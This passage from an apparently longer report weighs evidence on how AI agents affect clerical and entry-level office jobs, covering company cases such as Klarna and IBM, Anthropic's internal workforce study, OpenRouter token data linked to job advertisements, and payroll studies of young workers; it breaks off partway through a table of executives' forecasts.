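The Bulgarian contractors were not on the insurer's payroll, so its headcount would show no change. Other firms also seem to have cut contractors first. For *Working with AI* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, did 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. Nine had cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) explains that the cuts fell particularly on offshore contractors, and that the researchers see them as a possible early warning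 for countries that sell office services abroad.

A firm can let an outsourcing contract lapse without redundancy pay or an announcement. It has probably also had to describe the work clearly enough for people in another country to do it, which makes the work easier to hand to an AI agent. O2's software robots likewise reduced its provider's staff in India before they affected O2's own employees.

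### Klarna, Salesforce, IBM and Commonwealth Bank

The four cases that people cite most often began between 2023 and 2025. They concern customer service and personnel questions more than data entry.

| Company and work | System | Reported effect on staff | Later development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, a Swedish payments company: customer service chats | Assistant built with OpenAI | In 2024 Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. | In 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, but raised its figure for the assistant to 853. |
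| Salesforce, a US software company: customer support | Its own product, Agentforce | In 2025 its chief executive said support staff had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000. | The company said it had moved hundreds of them to other departments. |
| IBM: routine personnel questions | Its own assistant, AskHR | In 2025 its chief executive said AI had replaced the work of a few hundred personnel staff. | Total employment had risen, and in early 2026 IBM planned to triple entry-level hiring in the US. |
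| Commonwealth Bank of Australia: telephone calls | A voice bot | In July 2025 the bank announced 45 job cuts. | It reversed them in August 2025. |

Salesforce and IBM were describing the success of the kind of system they sell. Klarna was preparing to go public, and investors like companies that can grow without hiring.

Klarna's AI assistant took on more work after the company began recruiting people for customer service again, although Klarna is often described as having replaced its staff with AI and then changed its mind. Its chief executive said in 2025 that the company had paid too much attention to cost and that quality had suffered, but the new recruitment started as a small pilot. Klarna's own headcount fell from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900 in late 2025, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. Outside providers employed most of the customer service agents, so the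 853 full-time equivalents of work attributed to the assistant mostly don't overlap with the fall of 2,600 employees.

Salesforce's support department lost 4,000 posts, but the company hasn't published how many went through layoffs, departures or transfers. The few hundred personnel posts cut at IBM were roughly 0.1% of its workforce. IBM said that cutting them paid for more programmers and salespeople, which helps its total employment, but the personnel staff didn't necessarily get those jobs.

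### Hiring less

Dismissals were rare among the 58 businesses that Anthropic studied. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) is the source for the first, second and last rows below. A business can appear in more than one row.

| What the business did because of AI | Businesses, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Hired fewer people | about 39 (two-thirds) |
| Hired more people | 10 |
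| Cut outsourced work | 9 |
| Dismissed someone after eliminating the position | 2 |

According to Neely, most of the reductions were at companies that planned to handle their growth with existing staff. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. The ten companies that hired more did so mainly to introduce the AI tools, so the new jobs probably suited few of the people who would have filled the old ones.

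One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, work similar to an accounts clerk's. It then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. That is a large reduction, but a hiring plan is only a forecast. Managers may have asked for more reviewers than they expected to get, and the company might have dropped some of the posts anyway if business had slowed. It may also have kept all the reviewers it already employed.

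Another company decided it didn't need junior analysts, because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. This automates some of the work and moves some of it to the executives, much as managers began typing their own letters when they got computers. 虎嗅网 also mentions a start-up that said it would need four times as many employees without AI. That claim can't be checked against an earlier headcount, because the start-up never employed the larger staff.

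Large companies also describe hiring fewer people. Neely quotes the finance chief of ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, telling investors in October 2026 that "we're able to not hire as many people". Mizuho's plan for its clerical staff also relies partly on reduced hiring.

These interviews may well understate job losses, because Anthropic was asking its own customers, and managers may not want to tell a supplier that they dismissed people. The finding of few layoffs also covers only the US, as Faisal notes, so a company could dismiss a whole team in Manila without contradicting it. On the other hand, managers who have paid for AI may credit it with savings that came from a cautious budget. The researchers chose the companies for variety rather than representativeness, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for American business as a whole.

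The interviews are more useful for showing where saved hours go. Among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut costs and 7% directly benefited employees, according to 虎嗅网. Only 1% gave employees more rest. Some employees were resting without telling anyone. An executive found that staff didn't want to reveal how much time AI saved them, because they hoped to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs. Such hours would not show up in a company's headcount, output or count of capacity hours.

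Faisal reports that staff had also used AI to build their own small programs. Of about 100 that the researchers could classify, 80% automated manual work, such as updating spreadsheets and chasing documents. Much of this work is clerical data transfer, but sales and operations staff did it as a small part of their jobs. As with the GSA's survey bot, a program that saves each of them an hour a week doesn't make any of their jobs unnecessary.

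Interviewees thought the most valuable uses of AI involved reorganising the work. Some companies made one person responsible for a whole process, much as Cabot Bank did with its exceptions clerks.

### Anthropic's own workforce

The most detailed account of a single company is *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic and had access to its personnel records, logs of AI use, calendars and hiring scorecards. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the main figures.

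| Measure | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior share of people hired for technical jobs | 27% (early 2025) | 9% |
| Junior share of technical staff | 21% (early 2025) | 14% |
| Share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents | 10% | 22% |

Engineers' code contributions also grew fivefold in six months. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase wasn't simply due to hiring more productive people. Other changes at the same time may have contributed, such as the pressure to work faster that employees described.

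The company probably employs more junior technical staff than before, even though their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Their number would have fallen only if technical staff as a whole had grown by less than 50%, and the company tripled in size in a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). It is less clear whether the company hires fewer of them each year, which would be true only if total technical hiring had less than tripled.

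It is also unclear how much of the shift AI caused. In an internal survey in April, only about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. A famous company that is growing fast can attract plenty of experienced applicants, and might have preferred them even without AI.

The company's administrative, finance and personnel departments have stayed small as it has grown, and output per person has risen in accounts payable. Agents and automated checks partly explain this, but 华尔街见闻 also lists the outsourcing of support requests as a cause. Without figures for the outside provider's staff, nobody can say how much labour the company saved and how much it moved to the provider. The same problem arises with the firms that centralised their accounts departments after installing ERP.

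The study found that by August, agents working under employees' direction logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. An employee can start several agents on the same problem and throw most of the results away, so this ratio doesn't mean that the company would otherwise need six times as many people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In the formula from earlier, supervision (*M*) has offset a good part of the saving on *V* and *t*.

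Other firms shouldn't expect the same results, partly because Anthropic's rapid growth made it easy to move staff to new work. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and it had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). When AI took over the short pieces of text that one design team wrote for the website, the team moved to writing instructions and tests for Claude. An insurer whose sales are flat may have no new work to offer its clerks.

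Anthropic's staff are also unusually technical, and they can ask the people who built the model for help when it fails. The company discourages work in private messages and unrecorded meetings, so its agents can find much of what they need in writing. At an ordinary firm, only one accounts clerk may remember the reason for an old discount.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the findings, since a study showing that Claude makes a company far more productive is good advertising for Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic's interest is a reason to be cautious about the study's emphasis, but less so about the hiring shares, which come from personnel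 records. Tsyvinski treats the study as early evidence from one organisation, which seems about right.

### Accountants who close the books sooner

Researchers can use field studies to measure work without relying on a manager's estimate of what AI saved. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) studied accountants who use software with generative AI. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed data from a software company on hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms.

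The software classifies transactions, summarises contracts and flags entries that look wrong. It does less than an agent that investigates a missing delivery, but it covers the part of bookkeeping closest to clerical data transfer. MIT Sloan summarises the results:

- Accountants who used AI moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality.
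- Firms that used AI closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, in about two weeks instead of more than three.
- Their ledgers were 12% more detailed.

The accountants also provided 55% more client support each week. The 8.5% shift away from data entry is about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week. If 55% more support means 55% more clients in the same hours, the time for each client fell by about 35%, far more than that shift can explain. Part of the difference may come from AI speeding up other tasks. CFO Dive also reports that the accountants logged more billable hours, so they may have spent more of the week on clients.

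Another part may be due to which accounting firms chose to use the software, rather than to AI. Firms that are well run or growing may be more likely to choose it, as Choi and Xie say in the registration of their follow-up experiment. That experiment compared recruits who had AI with a control group, so it can show whether AI makes a given task faster, but it can't easily show whether a firm wins more clients.

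Closing the books takes weeks largely because accountants wait for documents and answers, so the 7.5 days saved include waiting as well as work. Kahn's article gives a similar figure from the consultancy McKinsey, whose pilot agent cut the time to scope a client's project from 20 days to two. Neither figure measures how many people the firm needs.

The study doesn't measure employment either. If ten accountants at a practice each handled 55% more clients, the practice would need only six or seven of them for its existing clients. It could let three or four go or look for more clients. The accountants in the study seem to have taken on more clients. If those clients came from other practices, those practices may have cut some jobs.

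Stanford Graduate School of Business describes early evidence that some AI errors got past the people who were supposed to check for them. Experienced accountants did better because they stepped in more often when the software gave its answer a low confidence score. Of the accountants surveyed, 62% worried about AI errors and 37% about the stability of their jobs.

### More code than finished software

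A company that plans its staffing around one step of a process can overestimate how much AI will raise its output. In programming, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Besides writing code, somebody has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and release it, and those steps didn't speed up as much.

Judging by releases, a company would now need about 77 programmers to do the work of 100. Coding activity per programmer is 2.8 times what it was, so a manager who looked only at that might keep 36 and dismiss 64. The company would then have about 41 too few programmers to maintain its rate of releases.

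Writing code, which rose fivefold at Anthropic, is also an early step in the work. Choi and Xie studied the month-end close, which is closer to finished work, so their study is more useful for judging an accounts department, even though its comparison between firms is weaker.

### What executives report

Surveys of executives give a rough idea of how common each outcome is. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026), a report by the financial data company S&P Global, combines two such surveys. In one, organisations that had invested in AI gave one or more aims for it. Of these, 64% named process efficiency, 59% employee productivity and 24% a lower headcount.

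The third figure may understate how many organisations wanted to cut staff. A firm that wants a more efficient accounts department may well expect it to need fewer clerks, and an executive may prefer to call that efficiency. Even at face value, nearly a quarter of the organisations were trying to reduce headcount.

The other survey asked businesses around the world whether AI had raised or lowered their number of employees. S&P Global reports the answers as a balance, the percentage that added staff minus the percentage that cut them.

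| Group | Balance |
|---|---|
| All businesses, over 2024 | 0 |
| All businesses, over 2025 | −5 |
| All businesses, expected for 2026 | −2 |
| Small businesses, expected for 2026 | +3 |
| Medium-sized businesses, expected for 2026 | +2 |
| Large businesses, expected for 2026 | −13 |

A balance of −5 means that the percentage of businesses cutting staff was five points higher than the percentage adding staff. For example, 5% might have cut staff and none added any, or 30% might have cut and 25% added. The balance doesn't measure how many jobs were lost, because it counts a firm that lost one clerk the same as a firm that lost 1,000. Since large businesses employ more people and were more pessimistic, the effect on jobs could be worse than the overall balance suggests. Small differences between balances deserve little weight. The report gives −7 for manufacturing and −6 for services in 2025,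 and it is hard to see how those average to −5.

Office work made up a large part of the cuts. Of the types of role that businesses said AI had made redundant, 23% were in administration, 8% in data entry and 8% in accounting and finance. The roles that AI created were mostly technical, such as AI research and data analysis. The shares for roles cut and roles created are based on separate totals, so they don't show how many clerical jobs were lost for each technical job created.

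Few of the projects seem advanced enough to replace anyone. Only 22% aimed to have AI act without a person, and only 37% of those launched in the past year were live and delivering value. One French business with fewer than 20 employees used AI to catch discrepancies between purchase orders and invoices. A firm of that size may have one bookkeeper, who still has to pay suppliers, answer the phone and run the payroll.

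The survey's answers about employment date from November 2025, before the more capable agents of 2026, so a repeat could produce quite different results.

### Layoff announcements that mention AI

A company that says it is cutting 500 jobs because of AI may mean that agents now do the work of 500 people, that managers expect agents to do that work next year, or that the company needs the money to pay for its AI projects. In the last case, AI does none of the work of the people laid off, and the remaining employees have to share it out or leave it undone.

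Companies also have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI when something else caused them. Investors would rather hear about new technology than about falling sales or overhiring. Similarly, in the 1990s Pacific Bell attributed 10,000 layoffs to reengineering before its new processes were ready.

Suppose a firm has 60 accounts clerks and its sales fall by 25%, so it needs only 45. It also introduces an agent that saves 10% of the remaining work, or four to five posts. The firm cuts 20 jobs and announces that AI is changing how it operates. The announcement is true, but the agent accounts for less than a quarter of the cuts.

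Large companies have been shrinking, mostly for reasons other than AI. De Lima and colleagues report that 83% of the roughly 1,200 companies in a global share index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. That is surprisingly high for a year without a deep recession, and it may partly reflect how the data were compiled. Yu and colleagues found that only 21% of companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US firms, were using AI in production or had built it deeply into their processes in 2025. If the same share of companies in the global index used AI this way, and all of them cut jobs because of it, about three-quarters of the shrinking companies would still have shrunk for other reasons. Yu and colleagues also found no significant link between a company's use of AI and its revenue per employee, which should rise if AI were replacing many workers.

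Layoff announcements can also understate AI's effect on jobs, because a company that grows without hiring, or doesn't replace people who resign, has nothing to announce. Most of the staff reductions described in Anthropic's interviews happened in these two ways. A count of layoffs that mention AI will therefore miss many of the jobs that AI replaced, as well as counting some that were cut for other reasons.

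To attribute a job loss to an AI agent, one would want to know when the system started working, how much work there was before and after, and who does that work now, including contractors. Companies rarely publish any of this. Some of it became public at Commonwealth Bank because a union disputed the bank's plan to cut 45 jobs. The bank had said that its voice bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank then admitted that it had misjudged the matter and that the jobs were not redundant. Without the dispute, they would probably have been counted as jobs lost to AI.

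## What employment and hiring data show about AI agents

Case studies of AI agents cover one company at a time, often one that sells AI. Payroll records, job advertisements and government registers cover thousands of firms, but they rarely show which of those firms use agents. Most researchers have therefore studied generative AI in general, including chatbots that answer a question and leave the rest of the work to a person.

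Tsyvinski and three other economists, Nicola Borri, Anton Cheremukhin and Yukun Liu, produced the first estimates for agents in particular across the US economy.

### How fast agent use has grown

The four economists obtained records from OpenRouter, a company that passes its users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They counted a response as agentic if it ended with the model calling an outside tool, for example to query a database or write a file.

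| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 49.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8% |

In the year to September 2026, agentic tokens grew about 200-fold and other tokens about sixfold.

The share of tokens overstates agents' share of the work, because an agent reads the same material again at every turn. In the earlier invoice example, the model read 210,000 tokens to process one invoice, while a request to reword an email might take 1,000. In a small sample of requests that OpenRouter sorted by type between June and October 2026, agent tasks such as carrying out a workflow made up 14% of the requests but 33% of the tokens. Extracting and transforming data, the type closest to clerical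 data transfer, made up 19% of the requests but only 6% of the tokens. Some of that work wouldn't count as agentic. For example, a script might send a PDF to a model and get back the supplier's name and the total without the model calling any tool.

OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's token use, and its customers are probably not typical. A large firm that buys AI directly from OpenAI or Microsoft won't appear in its records. Models that anyone can download handled 69% of the tokens in the sample but accounted for a quarter of the spending. The figures are good evidence that agents spread very quickly, but they don't show much about how much an ordinary accounts department uses agents.

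### From share prices to job advertisements

OpenRouter's users are anonymous, so the economists had to infer which firms agents affect. They did this in four steps.

1. They calculated how fast agentic tokens grew each week.
2. For each listed US company, they took the last 26 weeks and estimated how its shares moved when agent use grew unusually fast.
3. They counted the company's new job advertisements, which the data company Lightcast collects from company websites and job boards. They matched 34.8 million advertisements to 1,784 companies.
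4. They compared later growth in advertisements at companies with higher and lower exposure. They allowed for the month, the industry and nine characteristics of the company, such as its size and sales growth.

In simplified form, the equation for the second step is:

r = α + β·F + γ·m + ε

Here *r* is the return on the company's shares in a given week, *F* is the growth in agentic tokens, *m* is the return on the whole stock market, β is the company's exposure, and ε is the part of *r* that *F* and *m* do not explain.

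"Exposure" has an unusual meaning here. A company has a high β if its shares tend to rise when agent use accelerates, and a negative β if they tend to fall. A manufacturer that could save on office staff might have a high β. An outsourcing company that could lose its clients to agents would probably have a low one, so it would count as less exposed even though its clerks' jobs may be at greater risk. In effect, the study tests whether companies that investors expect agents to help advertise fewer jobs than companies they expect agents to hurt.

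The table shows how much lower growth in advertisements was for each standard deviation of extra exposure.

| Comparison | Over 3 months | Over 6 months | Over 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available months | 0.87%, which could be chance | 2.11% | 3.20% |
| After Claude Code 2.0 | 3.38%, weak evidence | 4.73% | 4.33% |
| After Claude Code 2.0, within the same occupation | 2.55%, which could be chance | 3.28% | 3.24% |

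The average company in the study posted about 2,000 advertisements in six months, so 2.11% is about 42 of them.

The economists chose the 29 September 2025 release of version 2.0 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because it made agents considerably more capable and agents' share of tokens rose every month afterwards. They fixed each company's exposure at its value three days before the release because a later event, such as a profit warning, could have moved the share price and cut hiring at the same time.

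This comparison assumes that without the release, job advertisements would have grown at the same rate at companies with high and low exposure. The economists tested this assumption on earlier months and found no clear relation between exposure and advertisements from January 2024 until the release. From October 2025 to June 2026, the estimated relation was negative in every month.

Much of the effect came from a lack of growth in job advertisements at the most exposed companies. In the nine months after the release, the most exposed quarter of companies advertised about 1% fewer jobs than just before it, while the least exposed quarter advertised about 7% more.

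The drop was concentrated in non-senior jobs. After controlling for general AI exposure, one standard deviation more agent exposure was associated with 4.5% lower growth in advertisements for non-senior jobs and no clear change for senior ones. But the non-senior category covers about nine-tenths of all advertisements, and jobs with junior titles did not do clearly worse than the rest. The study is therefore better evidence that senior jobs avoided the drop than that entry-level jobs were hit hardest.

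### What else could explain the drop

Tsyvinski and colleagues got similar results when they estimated exposure over 20 to 34 weeks and when they used other standard models of share returns. Growth in non-agentic tokens generally did not predict job advertisements. Companies with higher exposure were also 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months, against an average of 5.5%. This suggests that share prices contain some information about agents, although a company may mention agents because it sells them.

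A coincidence in the stock market could still have affected the results. All the exposures in the Claude Code comparison come from the same 26 weeks, which began in early April 2025, when new US tariffs caused sharp swings in share prices. If agent use jumped in weeks with good news about trade, companies sensitive to tariffs would look exposed to agents. Adjusting for overall market movements doesn't fully solve this, because tariffs hurt some companies more than others. The test on earlier months is somewhat reassuring, since companies worried about tariffs would probably have cut their hiring before October.

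The pattern across jobs is harder to explain. After the release, the estimated drop was 2.7% in sales and office jobs and 2.8% in production and transport jobs, even though agents can't do physical work such as driving a lorry. The drop was largest in health care and negligible in high technology, although Claude Code is a tool for programmers. Companies may have become more cautious about hiring in general, either because they expected savings from agents or for an unrelated reason. The analysis of all available months is more consistent with an effect of agents, as the estimated drop was 1.6% in sales and office jobs and 0.7% in production and transport jobs.

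Another odd result is that growth in agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download, had no relation to job advertisements, even though those models handled 65% of agentic tokens in the main analysis. The economists conclude that the most advanced closed models are what matters. They may be right, but a firm saves the same clerical hours whichever model processes its invoices. Share prices may have reflected news about the leading AI companies more than the use of agents.

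Job advertisements are also an indirect measure of employment. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees normally advertises and fills 100 jobs in six months, and its advertisements fall by 4.73%. If each missing advertisement is a position left empty, the firm ends up with about 995 employees, or 0.5% fewer. If it advertised less because fewer people resigned, it still has 1,000. The study can't distinguish between these cases.

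### Young workers on US payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. This grouping does not measure whether employers use AI.

Total employment in the study's sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three, a relative decline of about 19% for the most exposed groups. Older workers had no comparable gap.

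The gap arose because employers hired fewer people. Since 2022, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, whether by resigning or being dismissed, and this decline was at least as large as in other occupations. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and co-authors that suggests higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California.

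A hiring cut would show up first among young workers even if AI threatened all ages equally. Everyone in the 22–25 group ages out within four years, so the group shrinks quickly if fewer people join, while a group of workers in their forties might hardly change. The researchers acknowledge a version of this objection but reply that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than this effect can explain, and that the gap is similar in occupations that don't require a degree.

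Young workers' employment also seems to depend on how an occupation uses AI. The researchers used Anthropic's records of conversations with its model Claude to separate uses that automate a task from uses that help a person do it. Asking Claude to fill in a spreadsheet from invoices would probably count as automation, unlike asking for comments on a draft. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use. Use that helped people showed no such slowdown and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

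AI may not account for the whole 19%. In a related comparison between the most and least exposed occupations, controlling for education halved the estimate from 18 to 9 percentage points. This may be because graduates tend to do the kind of work AI can do, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect, or because graduates had a separate problem, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The most exposed occupations had also been losing ground to the least exposed since mid-2020, well before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 that decline had only reversed an earlier pandemic boom, and it has gone much further since.

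Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' summary, reports that the two sources differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, and that the discrepancy comes partly from changes to the survey's weights.

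Agents in particular can't explain most of the gap. It was already 15% in July 2025, when agents accounted for 8% of OpenRouter's tokens. Over the next 11 months, agents' share rose to 64% and the gap grew by four percentage points, no faster than before. Agents may have helped to keep it growing, but there is no sign so far that they sped it up.

Interest rates are another possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those two events. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed. However, they warn that their measure of sensitivity works best for industries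 that produce goods.

Studies using other data sources and countries mostly found effects in the same direction, but smaller. Tucker, using US Census Bureau data, found a 12.4% decline for workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that some of these trends may have begun before ChatGPT. Lodefalk (2026) also studied the roles of AI and monetary policy in Sweden. A Swedish comparison modelled on the ADP study found a 5.5% decline among the most exposed young workers by early 2025. Norwegian SciTech News (2026) reported that Facius and Iacono, using Norwegian data going back to 2015, found effects too small to distinguish from chance.

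### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

If AI is why employers are hiring fewer young people, hiring should have fallen more at firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard could test this because they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official employment records. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including office clerks and customer support workers.

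They found the same decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Those workplaces did not hire fewer people or lose more staff, even when they also paid for chatbots and training. This is probably the strongest evidence against blaming the early decline on AI. But a firm that stops hiring because it expects to use AI next year could be counted among the workplaces that don't encourage chatbots, even though AI affected its hiring. So could a firm that loses business to a competitor with AI. The data end in December 2024, when agents had barely begun to spread.

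SIEPR cites a study by the expense management company Ramp in which employment at U.S. firms that bought AI rose by 10% over the next two years, mainly at those that spent the most per employee. Growing firms have more money to spend on software, so AI may not have caused the growth. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses.

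Tsyvinski and colleagues summarise the February 2026 version of a paper by Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller. By their account, AI reduced demand for the tasks it could do, but workers moved to other tasks and the firms that adopted AI grew, which offset much of the effect on employment.

Suppose AI takes over work equal to four of a firm's ten clerical posts. If the clerks take on other work equal to two posts, and business growth adds another one and a half, the firm loses only half a post. If the firm won its new business from a competitor, a study of firms that adopted AI wouldn't count any clerical jobs the competitor lost.

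According to SIEPR, a Federal Reserve note from March 2026 found no evidence that adopting AI had reduced firms' job advertisements. This finding and the agent study's can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because the note concerns AI in general and could include at most a few months of data after the release of Claude Code 2.0.

### Clerks, customer service and contractors

The evidence on particular office jobs is more limited. The agent study's sales and office category includes both shop assistants and accounts clerks, so its estimates could reflect either group.

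According to SIEPR, the number of young customer service representatives in the ADP data fell notably after 2022, while the number of older ones stayed roughly stable or grew. In a large call centre, an AI assistant raised output per hour by 15% on average and by 30% among new and less skilled staff. With the average gain, 87 people could handle the calls that previously required 100. The centre could reduce its staff by leaving vacancies unfilled, which would mostly affect people looking for their first job. But hiring new staff is also more worthwhile if they become productive sooner, so it isn't obvious whether the assistant would lead the centre to hire fewer of them or more.

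The part of the ADP study most relevant to clerks compares occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Among these, the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations extended to workers up to the age of 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates. This makes sense for data entry, since a clerk with 20 years' experience may not type an invoice much better than one with two. Experience is more useful to a clerk who investigates disputed invoices.

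The researchers also found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home. They take this as a sign that outsourcing and remote work are not the only causes. The test is weak for clerks, because the classification they used treats bookkeeping and filing clerks' jobs as hard to do from home, yet firms have been sending bookkeeping abroad for decades.

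In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on clerks' earnings or hours. But people who used chatbots were more likely to change occupation, and moves into office support and IT support were among the most common. Chatbots may have helped people without formal qualifications move into office jobs. That would benefit the people who moved, but existing clerks would face more competition.

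None of these datasets is suited to measuring losses among outsourced workers abroad, who were among the first to lose work in several of the company cases. Measuring them would require payroll or contract records from the outsourcing providers.

### What studies that find no effect can exclude

Several studies have found no clear effect of AI on employment in exposed occupations. SIEPR cites one of them, by the Budget Lab at Yale University, as evidence that employment in these occupations has been fairly stable. AI may have had no effect, or the effect may be too small for the data to show.

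Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large a job loss could go unnoticed. US workers say generative AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. If employers had turned all of that time into job cuts or unfilled vacancies, it would amount to roughly 2 to 3.5 million of the 155.5 million US jobs. Even a loss of that size would be hard to detect over more than three years in which employment also changed for many other reasons.

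To compare the studies with this worst case, they assumed that employment in an occupation changes as follows:

change in employment ≈ −q × share of working time spent using AI

The number *q* measures how strongly employment responds to AI use. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for every hour they spend using AI, so *q* is 0.36 if all the saved time becomes lower employment and 0 if it all becomes extra output or longer breaks.

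If an occupation has 100 clerks who each spend a tenth of their time using AI, together they save the work of about 3.6 clerks. A study can show that employers didn't cut all 3.6 jobs only if it is precise enough to rule out a 3.6% fall in employment.

Meng and Chen re-estimated two of the null results with data from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Neither new estimate was precise enough to be conclusive.

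| Null result | Largest *q* compatible with the data | *q* if all saved time became lower employment |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab comparison | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Comparison by Chandar | 0.45 | 0.35 |

In the example, the Budget Lab comparison can rule out a loss of more than about 3.9 posts, but not a loss of 3.6. The data are also consistent with no loss at all, and employers are unlikely to have cut a job for every job's worth of time saved. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

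The calculation also sets an upper limit on job losses. US workers spent between 4% and 6% of their hours using generative AI over the period. With a *q* of 0.39, that implies a loss of at most about 2.5% of all jobs, so on the same assumptions the data exclude a loss of 5%.

The assumptions are strong. The response to AI must be the same in every occupation, and the time workers spend using AI must be proportional to their occupation's exposure score. If dismissed clerks found work in less exposed occupations, the comparison would overstate the loss. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they made some of their choices after seeing the results. Since 0.39 is close to 0.36, a small change in method could reverse the result of the Budget Lab comparison.

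Agents will make this kind of calculation harder, because it relies on workers' own reports of how long they use AI. If an agent starts processing invoices overnight, a clerk who used to spend an hour a day with a chatbot might truthfully report using AI less, even though software now does more of the work.

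## Whether the earlier record predicts the effect of AI agents

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Middleware, ERP systems and RPA did not cause job losses on that scale so quickly. Whether this is a good reason to doubt his forecast depends on what slowed those technologies and whether it will also slow agents.

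### Current forecasts

Amodei has since changed his forecast. In May 2026, he suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people may do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, but gave no percentage or date. The same month, Anthropic accepted in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) that some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much".

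In November 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported that Amodei's warning was about growing numbers of entry-level office workers, which is vaguer than saying half of them. The five years end in May 2030 if counted from the original interview, or in late 2031 if counted from November 2026.

Other executives and economists disagree about the size and speed of the effect. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set the boldest deadline (Fortune, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, is at the other extreme in *People talk about AI reducing jobs — complete nonsense* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). A survey by the accounting firm KPMG also suggests that jobs will change more than they disappear (*Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI*, International Business Times, 2026).

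| Who | Date | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, with unemployment at 10–20% | 2026 to 2030 |
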